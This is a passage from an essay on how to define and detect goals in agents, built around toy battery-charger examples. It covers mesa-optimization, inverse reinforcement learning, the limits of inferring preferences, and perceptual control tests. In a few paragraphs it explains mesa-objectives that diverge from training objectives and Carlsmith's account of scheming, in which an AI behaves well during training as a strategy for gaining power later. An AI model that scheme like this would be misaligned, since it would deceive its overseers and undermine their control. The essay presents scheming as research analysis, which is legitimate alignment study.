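On a rival view, an agent has a goal if something inside it represents an outcome and it uses that representation to choose its actions. Of the three chargers, only the planning one meets this condition. On this view, the mouse's behaviour is only evidence about its goal.

One reason to hold this view is that a thing can serve a purpose without pursuing it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without trying to. Its designer searched through possible caps for one that would hold water, so the goal was the designer's. The paper also offers evolution as a looser analogy. Evolution favoured organisms that passed on their genes, and plants pass on theirs by following responses that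 evolution selected. Humans also plan for ends of their own, and some decide not to have children, which nobody would predict from evolution's criterion alone.

Representing outcomes also lets an agent combine them. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that someone who wants to run a marathon and also wants to avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured. The runner can then start stretching after learning that it prevents injuries. Combining behaviours directly works less well. Suppose a rat knows one route that collects a small blue cheese on the way to a big cheese, and another that collects a small pink one. Averaging the routes might take it straight to the big cheese and miss both small pieces. If it combines the goals first, it can work out a route that collects all three. This is a good reason for an agent to represent its goals, but it does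 not prove that an agent without such representations has no goals. Abel and Ho do not require that something can be combined with other goals to count as a goal.

### Search and explicit objectives

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as actions or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective that it explicitly represents. The planning charger is a minimal example. Its objective is closeness to 50, and it searches by scoring its two options, waiting and recharging. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour, so a planner and a table could act identically even though only the planner is an optimizer.

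Training is also a search through possible network weights for ones that do well on the training objective. If it finds a network that plans, that network is a second optimizer, and its objective may differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective made the network perform well in training.

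Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and would do equally well either way. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, the goal that a policy appears to pursue. They define the latter as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, at least the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap. Because an optimizer computes its actions from its mesa-objective, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to keep pursuing that objective when circumstances change. They concede in a footnote that this assumes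 search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Ngo's six criteria

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo thought this definition was a promising start but too broad, because it does not distinguish between a planner with aims in the world and gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which improves a network through many small adjustments.

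Ngo agreed that researchers need to look inside an agent, because an agent can pursue a goal but choose its actions badly. Measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness allow for this by fitting a level of skill, but they treat mistakes as random. If an agent makes the same mistake every time, its behaviour may look like the successful pursuit of another goal.

In 2020 Ngo proposed six criteria for goal-directed agency, each a matter of degree. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the planning charger.

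| Criterion | What the agent does | Planning charger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Models the battery but not itself |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Considers two actions, one step ahead |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Does nothing else |
| Scale | Takes account of effects far away and far in the future | Looks only at the next charge level |
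| Coherence | Is internally united behind the plan it judges best | Has no competing aims |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | Chooses afresh at each step but cannot revise its model |

Ngo did not claim that the list was complete. Some of the criteria seem to measure how formidable an agent is rather than whether it has a goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* requires only that an agent divide into a goal and a process that optimizes for it. It leaves out far-sightedness for a similar reason. A far-sighted agent may be more dangerous, but it could differ internally from a short-sighted one only in its discount factor.

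The criteria lead to different conclusions about real systems. Shah counted OpenAI Five and AlphaStar as goal-directed, but Ngo thought they probably won their games without understanding what winning was or how their actions contributed to it.

### Goals in the agent's own concepts

Ngo also proposed describing an agent's goals using the agent's own concepts rather than a utility function over states of the world. These concepts could refer to outcomes, rules of conduct or the agent's own thoughts. Whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece would then depend on which concept it uses when it chooses. If it has no concept that distinguishes the two, the question may have no answer.

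On this proposal, a goal generalizes to new situations the way its concepts do. An agent that learned to gather resources in a small simulation might later apply its concept of a resource to the whole world. Ngo admitted that predicting what an agent will do from its concepts and how they will generalize looks intractable.

Abel and Ho apply to the content of goals the distinction linguistics makes between an expression's form and its meaning. The planning charger could score a predicted charge c as −|c − 50| or as 1000 − 3|c − 50| and make the same choices, because both formulas rank the charge levels in the same order. Abel and Ho regard such numbers as form and the preferences they express as meaning, so two agents can store different numbers and have the same goal. Their account of goals again involves behaviour, because the preferences they mainly discuss are between policies.

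The form also limits which goals an agent can have. Abel and Ho cite a proof that rewards which depend only on the current state cannot express every division of policies into good and bad. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and its designer wants it to press the same colour in both rooms but doesn't care which. If the reward depends only on the room and the button, then for red-red to beat red-blue, pressing red in the second room must be rewarded more than pressing blue, but for blue-blue to beat blue-red, the reverse must hold. No such reward works unless the agent's state also records which button it pressed last. It would therefore be a mistake to look inside every agent for something shaped like a reward function.

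### The argument from the next case

The main argument for placing goals in the mechanism has three steps:

1. Two systems can act alike in every case anyone has tried and still act differently in the next one.
2. Only the mechanism says how they will differ.
3. So the goal belongs to the mechanism.

Systems can act alike at first and then differ. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things may take exactly the same routes as long as every door is red.

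An observer can test how they will differ by putting a blue door in the maze, or make a reasonable guess from the agent's training, so it is too strong to claim that only examining the mechanism shows the difference. Examining the mechanism doesn't always settle the matter either. A researcher who found that the agent searches for routes would still have to discover whether its objective concerned doors or redness, and whether it would recognize a blue door as a door.

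Another problem is that the mechanism determines what every system does, including systems without goals. Anyone who has read all 101 of the table charger's entries can predict its behaviour perfectly. To support this view of goals, a small part of the mechanism must be enough to predict most of what the system does. The planning charger meets this condition, because the stored 50 and the model's two rules are enough to work out what it would choose at any charge level, and what it would choose if the rules were different.

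But if two agents act differently at a blue door, their possible behaviour differs, and Shimi's behavioural definition already covers what a system would do in every possible environment. The argument therefore shows that a finite record of actions does not determine an agent's goal, but not that the goal is anything more than the agent's complete behaviour.

This reply succeeds against the argument as stated, but it doesn't address two systems that would behave the same in every environment. The planning charger and the table charger are such a pair once the table's entry at 49 is changed to "wait". They still respond differently to internal changes. The engineer can make the planner hold 60 by changing one number, but has to change ten entries in the table, from 49 to 58, to get the same result. People who want to understand or modify an agent have reason to care about that difference,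 while those who only want to predict what it will do if left as it is may not.

### Two animats

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, the neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis (2017) argues that internal differences matter even between systems that perform equally well. The animats, simulated creatures with small neural networks, evolved to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Of 50 populations that evolved separately for 60,000 generations, 13 produced animats that never made a mistake.

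The experimenters selected these 13 animats for catching small blocks and avoiding large ones, so an observer can describe any of them as trying to do that. Albantakis asks whether this description corresponds to anything in the animats themselves. Six had networks with feedback connections, while the others only passed signals forwards. Albantakis applies integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness, on which elements that constrain each other can form a single entity with its own boundary. On this theory, a network without feedback is only a cascade of switches. Albantakis concludes that whether a goal means anything to a system depends on what the system is, not on what it does.

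This places goals inside the agent, but by a different criterion from Hubinger and colleagues', because two elements can feed back into each other without searching through anything. Albantakis also notes that a large enough network without feedback could in principle solve any task, which would include tasks that require planning. People who agree that goals lie in the mechanism may therefore disagree about which mechanism is required.

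A more widely useful point in the same essay is that an agent can contain information without using it. If a probe can read facts about the blocks from an animat's network, that shows only that the information is available to the researchers. Under the view that goals are representations, researchers therefore have to show both that the agent represents the outcome and that this representation affects its choices.

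*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes a similar distinction. It proposes operational criteria and intervention-based tests to separate the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". Its framework covers a continuum from simple dynamical systems to organisms and current AI. Interventions can help with this because they can show whether stored information has any effect. Stability may be a harder requirement to meet than storage. If stability means that the agent must protect the information from change, the planning charger fails, because it would not correct an error in its stored 50.

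### Clean and messy goals

Ngo worried that the idea of explicit representation was unclear, and asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Shah had similarly remarked that many humans are goal-directed although their brains have no built-in goal for choosing actions. If this view requires a goal to be stored separately, it might exclude many trained networks as well as people, who are the clearest examples of agents with goals.

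In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *clean* from *messy* goal-directedness. In the clean kind, an agent's thinking divides into a "goal slot" and an engine of knowledge and reasoning ability that pursues whatever is in the slot. In the messy kind, the pursuit of the goal emerges from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires, each active only in some situations, which makes it hard to separate what the agent wants from what it believes or can do.

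Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can reason through a task they have never seen before, which suggests a general-purpose engine. They also grab a cookie when they pass the jar, without deciding to.

As an extreme example, Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob would be distracted by horror and handle the animals less roughly. Bob's compassion is one of his values but also affects his abilities, so nobody could replace his values without changing his abilities.

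Defenders of this view can best respond by dropping the claim that goals are kept in a separate store. A representation can influence choices even if it is spread across a network and active only some of the time. Someone who drives to the shop to buy cookies is acting on a goal, while someone who grabs a cookie may not be acting on one at that moment. This seems a reasonable description of people, but it makes having a goal a matter of degree and makes goals much harder to locate.

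Carlsmith thinks messy systems will tend to be less robust. A trader with good instincts for the bond market may outperform one who reasons about every trade, but the same instincts could fail in cryptocurrency. However, Carlsmith does not think the distinction between messy systems and clean planners is fully clear, because even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that have no goals of their own, and a person on autopilot may be following a policy that adapts well.

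*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that agents that behave in a goal-directed way will also have goal-directed mechanisms, under assumptions that might include complicated goals and varied environments. If the conjecture is true, the two views would differ mainly on simple devices. But the post leaves open whether a collection of heuristics could reliably achieve complicated goals, and if one could, the conjecture would be false.

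The difference between clean and messy goals matters for *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith argues that scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does. A helpful model can rely heavily on good rules of thumb, whereas a schemer's good behaviour has to depend on a calculation, and the schemer must be ready to stop behaving well when the calculation comes out differently.

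### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that the search-based definition leaves out many powerful systems. A *selection* process, such as an algorithm that looks for good network weights, can try many options and evaluate each one, and only its final output matters. A *control* process, such as Demski's main example of a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world, where every action counts and earlier actions affect which ones are available later.

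Demski compared several systems that lie between a bottle cap and a chess program. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complex thermostat, and does complicated things in complicated environments without any obvious stored target. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, but probably steers by a formula. The chess program searches through possible moves to decide what to play, and it is also a controller because every move in the real game counts. Only the chess program counts as an optimizer by the 2019 definition, because it searches, though Demski thought that systems become agent-like somewhere before they reach the chess program's level.

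The missile is a problem for the view that having a goal requires search, because it can steer by a representation of its target without comparing options. A charger could work the same way. The planning charger recharges when c + 4 is closer to 50 than c − 1 is, which simplifies to c + 1.5 < 50. A charger that stored 50 and applied this formula would make the same choices without predicting the result of either action. It would still use a stored target to choose, so it seems arbitrary to deny that it has the goal.

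Search could then be one way of using a represented outcome, rather than a requirement for having a goal. A drawback of this change is that an ordinary thermostat, which stores a target temperature, also has a goal. Search still has an advantage when the battery changes. The 1.5 in the formula is the average of −1 and +4, so an engineer would have to rework it for a battery that charged at a different rate, whereas the planning charger would need only the new rate.

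Demski also suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system. A chess program is a controller when we ask how well it plays against a human, and a selection process when we ask how well it searches its tree of moves. If so, an account of what an agent achieves and an account of how it chooses may both be correct descriptions of the same agent. Demski admitted to still being somewhat confused about the distinction.

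### Verdicts on the three chargers

On the process view, the planning charger's goal is to hold the charge at 50, even when it fails to do so. If its sensor read 10 points too low, it would hold the battery near 60 while still aiming for 50. Someone who saw only the true charge would probably conclude that its goal was 60.

On this view, the table charger has no goal, even though it may have been trained to hold the charge near 50. It only looks up the entry for the current charge and never uses the point where the entries change from "recharge" to "wait", which is a reason not to treat that point as a representation of 50. The timed charger has no goal on this view either. Grouping the two together is a weakness of the view, because the table charger responds to the state of the battery and the timed charger does not.

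No experiment can refute a definition, but some results would make this one much less useful. The most damaging would be finding that an agent pursued a complicated goal flexibly in many unfamiliar environments using only local rules, with no representation of the outcome that influenced its choices. Researchers would need good reason to think they had not missed such a representation. It would also count against the view if researchers could identify the objectives that agents represent, but knowing them predicted behaviour in new environments no better than past behaviour did. If researchers altered what they took to be one agent's goal and its behaviour did not change, that would be weaker evidence, because they might have altered the wrong representation.

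## The view that goals depend on the observer's assumptions

On a third view, an agent's goal depends partly on what the observer assumes, whereas the views that locate goals in behaviour or in the mechanism both treat the goal as a fact about the agent. An agent's behaviour depends on both its goal and how it pursues that goal, and an observer sees only the combined effect. To infer the goal of the charger with the faulty sensor, an observer has to assume something about the sensor and about every other step between the goal and the action.

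### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that the agent acts optimally or makes only random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred about an agent's goals if nobody knows how rational it is. They split the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, so that its policy is π = p(R). A planner here is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It may be biased or perverse, and it need not predict anything.

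Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This is true because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward is. So even someone who knows what the agent does in every state cannot rule out any reward function.

The table charger makes a good example. Suppose its entry at 49 is "wait", so that it makes exactly the same choices as the planning charger. At least three pairs then produce its policy, where c is the charge after the action:

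- A best-picker takes the action with the higher reward, and the reward is −|c − 50|. It wants the charge near 50.
- A worst-picker takes the action with the lower reward, and the reward is |c − 50|. It wants the charge far from 50 and always does the opposite of what would help.
- An indifferent planner outputs the table whatever the reward is, and the reward is always 0. It wants nothing.

At a charge of 48, waiting leads to 47 and recharging leads to 52. The best-picker compares −3 with −2 and recharges. The worst-picker compares 3 with 2, takes the lower number and also recharges. The indifferent planner recharges because the table lists "recharge" for 48.

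The pairs make different predictions only if one half of each pair changes and the other stays the same. The table shows what each pair predicts from a starting charge of 50.

| Pair | As it is | With a competent planner and the same reward | With the same planner and a reward for being close to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-picker, wants a charge near 50 | Stays between 48 and 52 | No change | Rises to about 60 and stays there |
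| Worst-picker, wants a charge far from 50 | Stays between 48 and 52 | Fills the battery | Lets the battery run down |
| Indifferent planner, reward of 0 | Stays between 48 and 52 | Could do anything | No change |

In the second row, a competent planner rewarded for being far from 50 compares 49 with 54, recharges, and keeps recharging until the battery is full. In the third, the reward is always 0, so every action is equally good for a competent planner.

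Nobody can carry out these replacements on the table charger, because it has no separate planner or reward. The predictions matter to anyone who wants to help the agent or build a more capable version of it. Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind an AI that watches people, infers what they want and pursues it for them. An AI that accepted the worst-picker pair would "help" the charger by filling the battery. They also draw on an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards. If the AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its result will fall short of the best under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

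The worst-picker seems absurd, because it makes no sense to say that something that reliably brings the charge to 50 wants the opposite. Dennett would agree, since the intentional stance assumes from the start that the agent is roughly rational. That assumption is a good reason to reject the worst-picker, but it comes from the observer, not from the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, for instance, gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese the same score as one that always finds it.

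The assumption is also harder to apply to agents that are competent in some ways and not in others. Someone who fails to achieve an attainable goal did not necessarily want to fail. Treating failures as random noise does not account for mistakes that a person makes every time.

### Why the simplest explanation may not help

Scientists often choose the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. No planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces, because a program that describes the pair needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, to output the policy. The indifferent pair is close to the simplest possible, since it adds only an instruction to ignore the reward and a reward of zero to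 the policy. So is a best-picker whose reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes only a few more symbols. A sensible planner with its reward is therefore about as simple as the opposite pair, a planner that picks the worst action under the reversed reward. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, a three-bit difference makes the shorter one only eight times as likely. Which is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the largest number or the smallest.

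Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the indifferent pair, but someone could use an indifferent planner in half of the states and one that picks the best action in the other half, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward however they liked.

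Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than these artificial ones. They cite human biases as evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. It would also contain many choices that the person's behaviour does not determine, because people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures.

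The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the reasonable pair is more complex than the artificial ones. The reasonable pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that reproduces that behaviour might contain something like a person's desires and reasoning. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the artificial ones. This is already true of the battery, where "take the action that brings the charge closer to 50" is about as short as "recharge at 48 or below". Simplicity would then not exclude the reasonable pair, but it still wouldn't single it out.

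Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they presumably share many of these assumptions already.

### How finely to describe a goal

An observer who assumes that the agent is competent still has to decide how to describe its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard treat a goal as a state of the world in which the propositions p₁, …, pₙ are all true, and ask how an observer can distinguish an agent with this goal from one whose goal also includes a further proposition, pₙ₊₁. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The same problem arises if a proposition is replaced with a similar one, or with one that follows from it. A mouse that wants cheese might or might not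 be satisfied with cream cheese, or with legal ownership of the cheese.

The planning charger might aim for a charge near 50 in any battery, or only in a battery with a grey case. A tester could tell these two goals apart by painting a battery's case red, but other possible goals would remain, as with the mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard see this as a further reason to deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a formal model fits a system, and several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They add that the standard models leave a lot out, because they describe a single agent in an environment that does not respond to it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor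 sense of smell. Modelling such reasoning quickly makes the calculations too large to carry out.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on the model, but "not objective" seems too strong a conclusion. A train's speed also depends on what it is measured against, but once that is settled everyone gets the same answer. In the same way, two observers who agree on a list of candidate goals and on how competent the agent is will calculate the same score. Uncertainty about the details of a goal also does not make its broad outline uncertain. A tester may never find out whether a mouse would accept cream cheese and still have excellent evidence that it goes towards cheese rather than away from it. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

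### What an experimenter can find out

Both economists and machine-learning researchers try to infer preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that in both, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even if the agent is rational.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact extent of the ambiguity for one fixed environment. For any function Φ of the state, adding Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for each step leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one and γ is the discount factor. (If chance affects the next state, the formula uses the average of Φ(s′).) For the battery, if Φ is the charge and γ is 0.9, a step from 50 to 49 earns an extra 50 − 0.9 × 49 = 5.9. The best policy stays the same because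 the discounted extras over the whole future always add up to the starting charge, whatever the agent does. More data from the same environment therefore cannot show whether the reward includes these extras.

Changing the environment can help distinguish between goals that fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. In a different maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows that it values y and roughly how much.

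Amin and Singh then suppose that the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. The reward depends only on the state, and the agent knows the rules of each new environment and acts optimally in it. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. In each pairing, one action keeps the agent in its current state and the other moves it to the rival state, so the agent's choice shows which state it likes at least as much as the other. One experiment can compare many pairs. The experimenter then offers a choice between staying in a state for good and a gamble that leads to either the worst or the best state, and adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. If 30% is the highest risk of the worst state that the agent will accept, the value of staying is 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

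The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε. With the battery's 101 charge levels and a precision of 0.01, about 21 would be enough: seven to find the best level, seven to find the worst and seven to adjust the odds. They would leave undetermined only the reward's zero point and unit, which do not affect behaviour, and whether the reward is the same everywhere. No experiment can rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, because an agent that cares about nothing may do anything.

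The goals we infer for the chargers depend heavily on whether we assume they are optimal. Suppose the experimenter makes "recharge" move the charge between 30 and 60 and "wait" leave it where it is. The table charger moves from 30 to 60 and stays there, so it seems to like 60 at least as much as 30. If the two actions swap effects, it stays at 30 and leaves 60, so it seems to like 30 at least as much as 60. If it is optimal, only rewards that give 30 and 60 the same value fit both results. Similar experiments give the same result for every other pair of levels, so either the table charger has no preferences or it isn't optimal. The planning charger would pick 60 both times if it received the new rules, because 60 is closer to 50. But a worst-picker with the opposite reward would also pick 60 both times, so these experiments can never rule out that the planning charger is a worst-picker.

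One need not assume that an agent is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with several imperfect agents and a stated limit on how far each falls short of the best result. They keep only the rewards that are consistent with every limit. If the agents' behaviour is varied enough, this can narrow the rewards to those that an optimal agent's behaviour would have allowed, even if none of the agents is close to optimal. A strict enough limit would exclude the worst-picker, which does very badly by its own reward. But the limit is still an assumption about the planner, and if it is too strict, it may exclude the true reward.

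Such assumptions can be good enough for practical work. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million trips from Google Maps to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. It seems safe to assume that people usually choose routes they like, but it is less clear what to assume about an AI system in a situation unlike its training.

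### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict its choices, because they also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how well an observer can predict them. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility Y, a number between 0 and 1, and that the agent maximizes expected utility according to its own model of the world. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer doesn't know the rest of the agent's model, which guides the agent in new environments.

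Now an intervention forces some variable to take the value z. For each decision, let q be the probability of z in the original environment, let k be the probability of z together with the agent's current situation, and let m be the average utility when both occur. Bellot and colleagues derive a lowest and a highest expected utility that the agent could assign to the decision after the intervention:

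lowest = mk / (k + 1 − q)

highest = (mk + 1 − q) / (k + 1 − q)

The observer can rule out a decision if and only if its highest value is below the lowest value of some alternative. Because this condition is necessary, no other analysis of the same behaviour could rule out more decisions. If no decision meets the condition, then for each decision, some models of the agent that fit everything it has done favour that decision and others do not.

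In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients have level z. Among these patients, treatment A always works and treatment B works half the time. The AI now has to treat people who take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at z. There is no further information about the patient, so k = q = 0.4 and the formulas become mq and mq + 1 − q. Treatment A could have a value from 0.4 to 1, and treatment B from 0.2 to 0.8. These ranges overlap because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond at blood pressure z, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If more than two thirds of patients had that level to begin with and the success rates were the same, the observer could rule out treatment B.

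Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges. But if the agent knows that something has changed but not how, its earlier behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. The ranges also become uninformative if the agent has its own measure of success, such as its own idea of health, and the observer doesn't know how closely it matches the official one. If the agent's measure agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure shows that a patient is healthy, the ranges are informative again, but wider.

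These results support the idea that a goal can predict behaviour only when combined with assumptions about beliefs, although they are about prediction and not about what a goal is. They also show that incomplete assumptions can be useful, since the observer in the medical example could sometimes rule out a treatment without knowing the agent's model.

### Whether looking inside removes the need for assumptions

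Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case where an agent's goal seems to depend on the observer's assumptions. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants money and has judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, one could tell them apart by reading the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half.

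Looking inside an agent settles what its goal is only if its variables mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else, and neurons don't have names. So an investigator who looks inside an agent needs assumptions too, about what its parts represent.

Some of these are easier to test than assumptions about a whole planner. For example, the planning charger holds 60 if an engineer changes its stored number to 60, so it isn't following a fixed policy that ignores its target. But the engineer could still describe it as a best-picker that wants to be close to the stored number or as a worst-picker that wants to be far from it. Both descriptions fit the same code, and the only way to choose between them is to agree that an agent wants the outcomes its mechanism selects. Most people would readily accept that convention, and it is a much smaller assumption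 than perfect rationality.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic about identifying a network's goal by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many ways a network can implement the same goal. They admit that the failure might instead be due to the classifier itself. The experiment is also limited as evidence about agents, because sorting data points is not much like pursuing an outcome, and an investigator can examine a network's activity while it runs as well as its weights.

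Their other objection is harder to answer. A mouse with no concept of cheese might search for something yellow and reliably find cheese, because nothing else in its surroundings is yellow. Someone who could read its brain perfectly would find only the concept of yellow. Whether the mouse is looking for cheese would then depend partly on where it lives. A tester could put a yellow block next to a piece of white cheese and see which one the mouse goes to, but would still have to decide whether a mouse that chose the block had been looking for cheese before the test.

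## Disturbing the regulated quantity

A room may stay at 20 degrees because a thermostat keeps it there or because the weather is mild. Opening a window on a cold day will usually show which, because a thermostat would turn on the heating. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to keep a quantity steady should act when something changes that quantity, whatever a goal turns out to be. Disturbing the quantity is therefore a natural first test.

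### The test for the controlled variable

The best-developed version of this test comes from perceptual control theory, a psychological theory on which organisms act to keep what they perceive close to internally set values. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, call it the test for the controlled variable. As a procedure, it has five steps:

1. Guess which variable the system is regulating.
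2. Find a disturbance that should move that variable.
3. Calculate how far the variable would move if the system did nothing about it.
4. Apply the disturbance and compare. If the variable moves about as far as calculated, the system isn't regulating it. If it moves much less, and the system's own actions account for the difference, it probably is.
5. Rule out rival variables with disturbances that affect one candidate but not another.

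One example is a far-fetched guess that beavers build dams to quieten running water. When researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker, the beavers piled mud on the speaker. Unlike in most experiments, a manipulation that has no lasting effect is the positive result here, because it means that something cancelled the effect.

How much of a disturbance gets through depends on the *loop gain* G, which measures how strongly a signal affects itself on its way round the loop from perception to action and back. For a steady disturbance, Powers and colleagues derive

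p = r · G/(1 + G) + D/(1 + G)

where p is the perceived value, r is the set point and D is the change that the disturbance would cause if there were no response. With a loop gain of 9, a tenth of the disturbance gets through, and with a loop gain of 99, a hundredth. With no feedback, G is 0 and all of it gets through.

If the variable hardly moves, the system's actions must have offset the disturbance almost exactly. The size of the response therefore depends mainly on how strongly the disturbance and the actions each affect the variable in that environment, and very little on how the system works inside. Powers and colleagues call this the "behavioural illusion", because it can make a control system look like a simple chain from stimulus to response. It also limits what the test can show about planners, since two good regulators that work quite differently inside will respond to the same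 disturbance in nearly the same way.

The last step, ruling out rivals, can give surprising results. In one computer demonstration, three independent disturbances change a ball's position, shape and orientation. A person holds one of these steady with a mouse that affects all three equally, and the program almost always identifies which one. The mouse's movements correlate least with the aspect the person is controlling, because that aspect barely changes while the other two move with the mouse.

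### Distance or angle

A pursuit-tracking experiment shows that it can take a lot of work to tell which of two quantities a person is regulating. Two people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down unpredictably on a screen. The more obvious candidate for the regulated quantity is the vertical distance between target and cursor, t − c, but the angle, arctan((t − c)/s), where s is the horizontal separation, is also possible. The target's movements disturb both quantities, but changing s disturbs only the angle.

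The participants couldn't move the cursor sideways to cancel a change in s, so the experiment couldn't use the usual comparison. It used two simulated trackers instead, one controlling distance and the other controlling angle. Each participant did ten one-minute trials, one with an easy target and one with a difficult target at each of five separations. The widest separation was 980 pixels (20 cm).

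Both people and the angle model tracked less accurately as the separation grew, while the distance model did about equally well at every separation. The squared correlation (R²) between human and simulated performance, averaged over the two people, was .99 for the angle model and .51 for the distance model. The angle model gets worse because the same vertical error makes a smaller angle at a larger separation, which lowers the loop gain. An error of 1 cm makes an angle of about 11 degrees at a separation of 5 cm but only 3 degrees at 20 cm.

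A high correlation means only that two sets of scores rise and fall together. The angle model in fact tracked much better than either person at every separation. It needed added noise equal to 3% of its output range to perform at their level.

The distance hypothesis can also account for the overall scores if we suppose that people don't notice small vertical distances, and that the smallest distance they notice grows with the separation. With this threshold, a distance model matched the scores as well as the noisy angle model did. But it needed four separately fitted thresholds where the angle model needed one noise level, and it didn't explain why the threshold should grow. At wide separations the human cursors varied more around the target, as the angle model's did, while the threshold model's cursor stayed at a constant distance from it. The noisy angle model also fitted the moment-by-moment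 movements better at every separation, and the overall difference was statistically significant for both people.

This is good evidence against these two distance models, but the experiment tested only two people, and a distance model whose noise grew with the separation might have done better. The experiment is also relevant to Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about how finely to describe a goal, because a well-chosen disturbance distinguished the two hypotheses even though "keep the cursor on the target" fits both.

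### Draining the chargers

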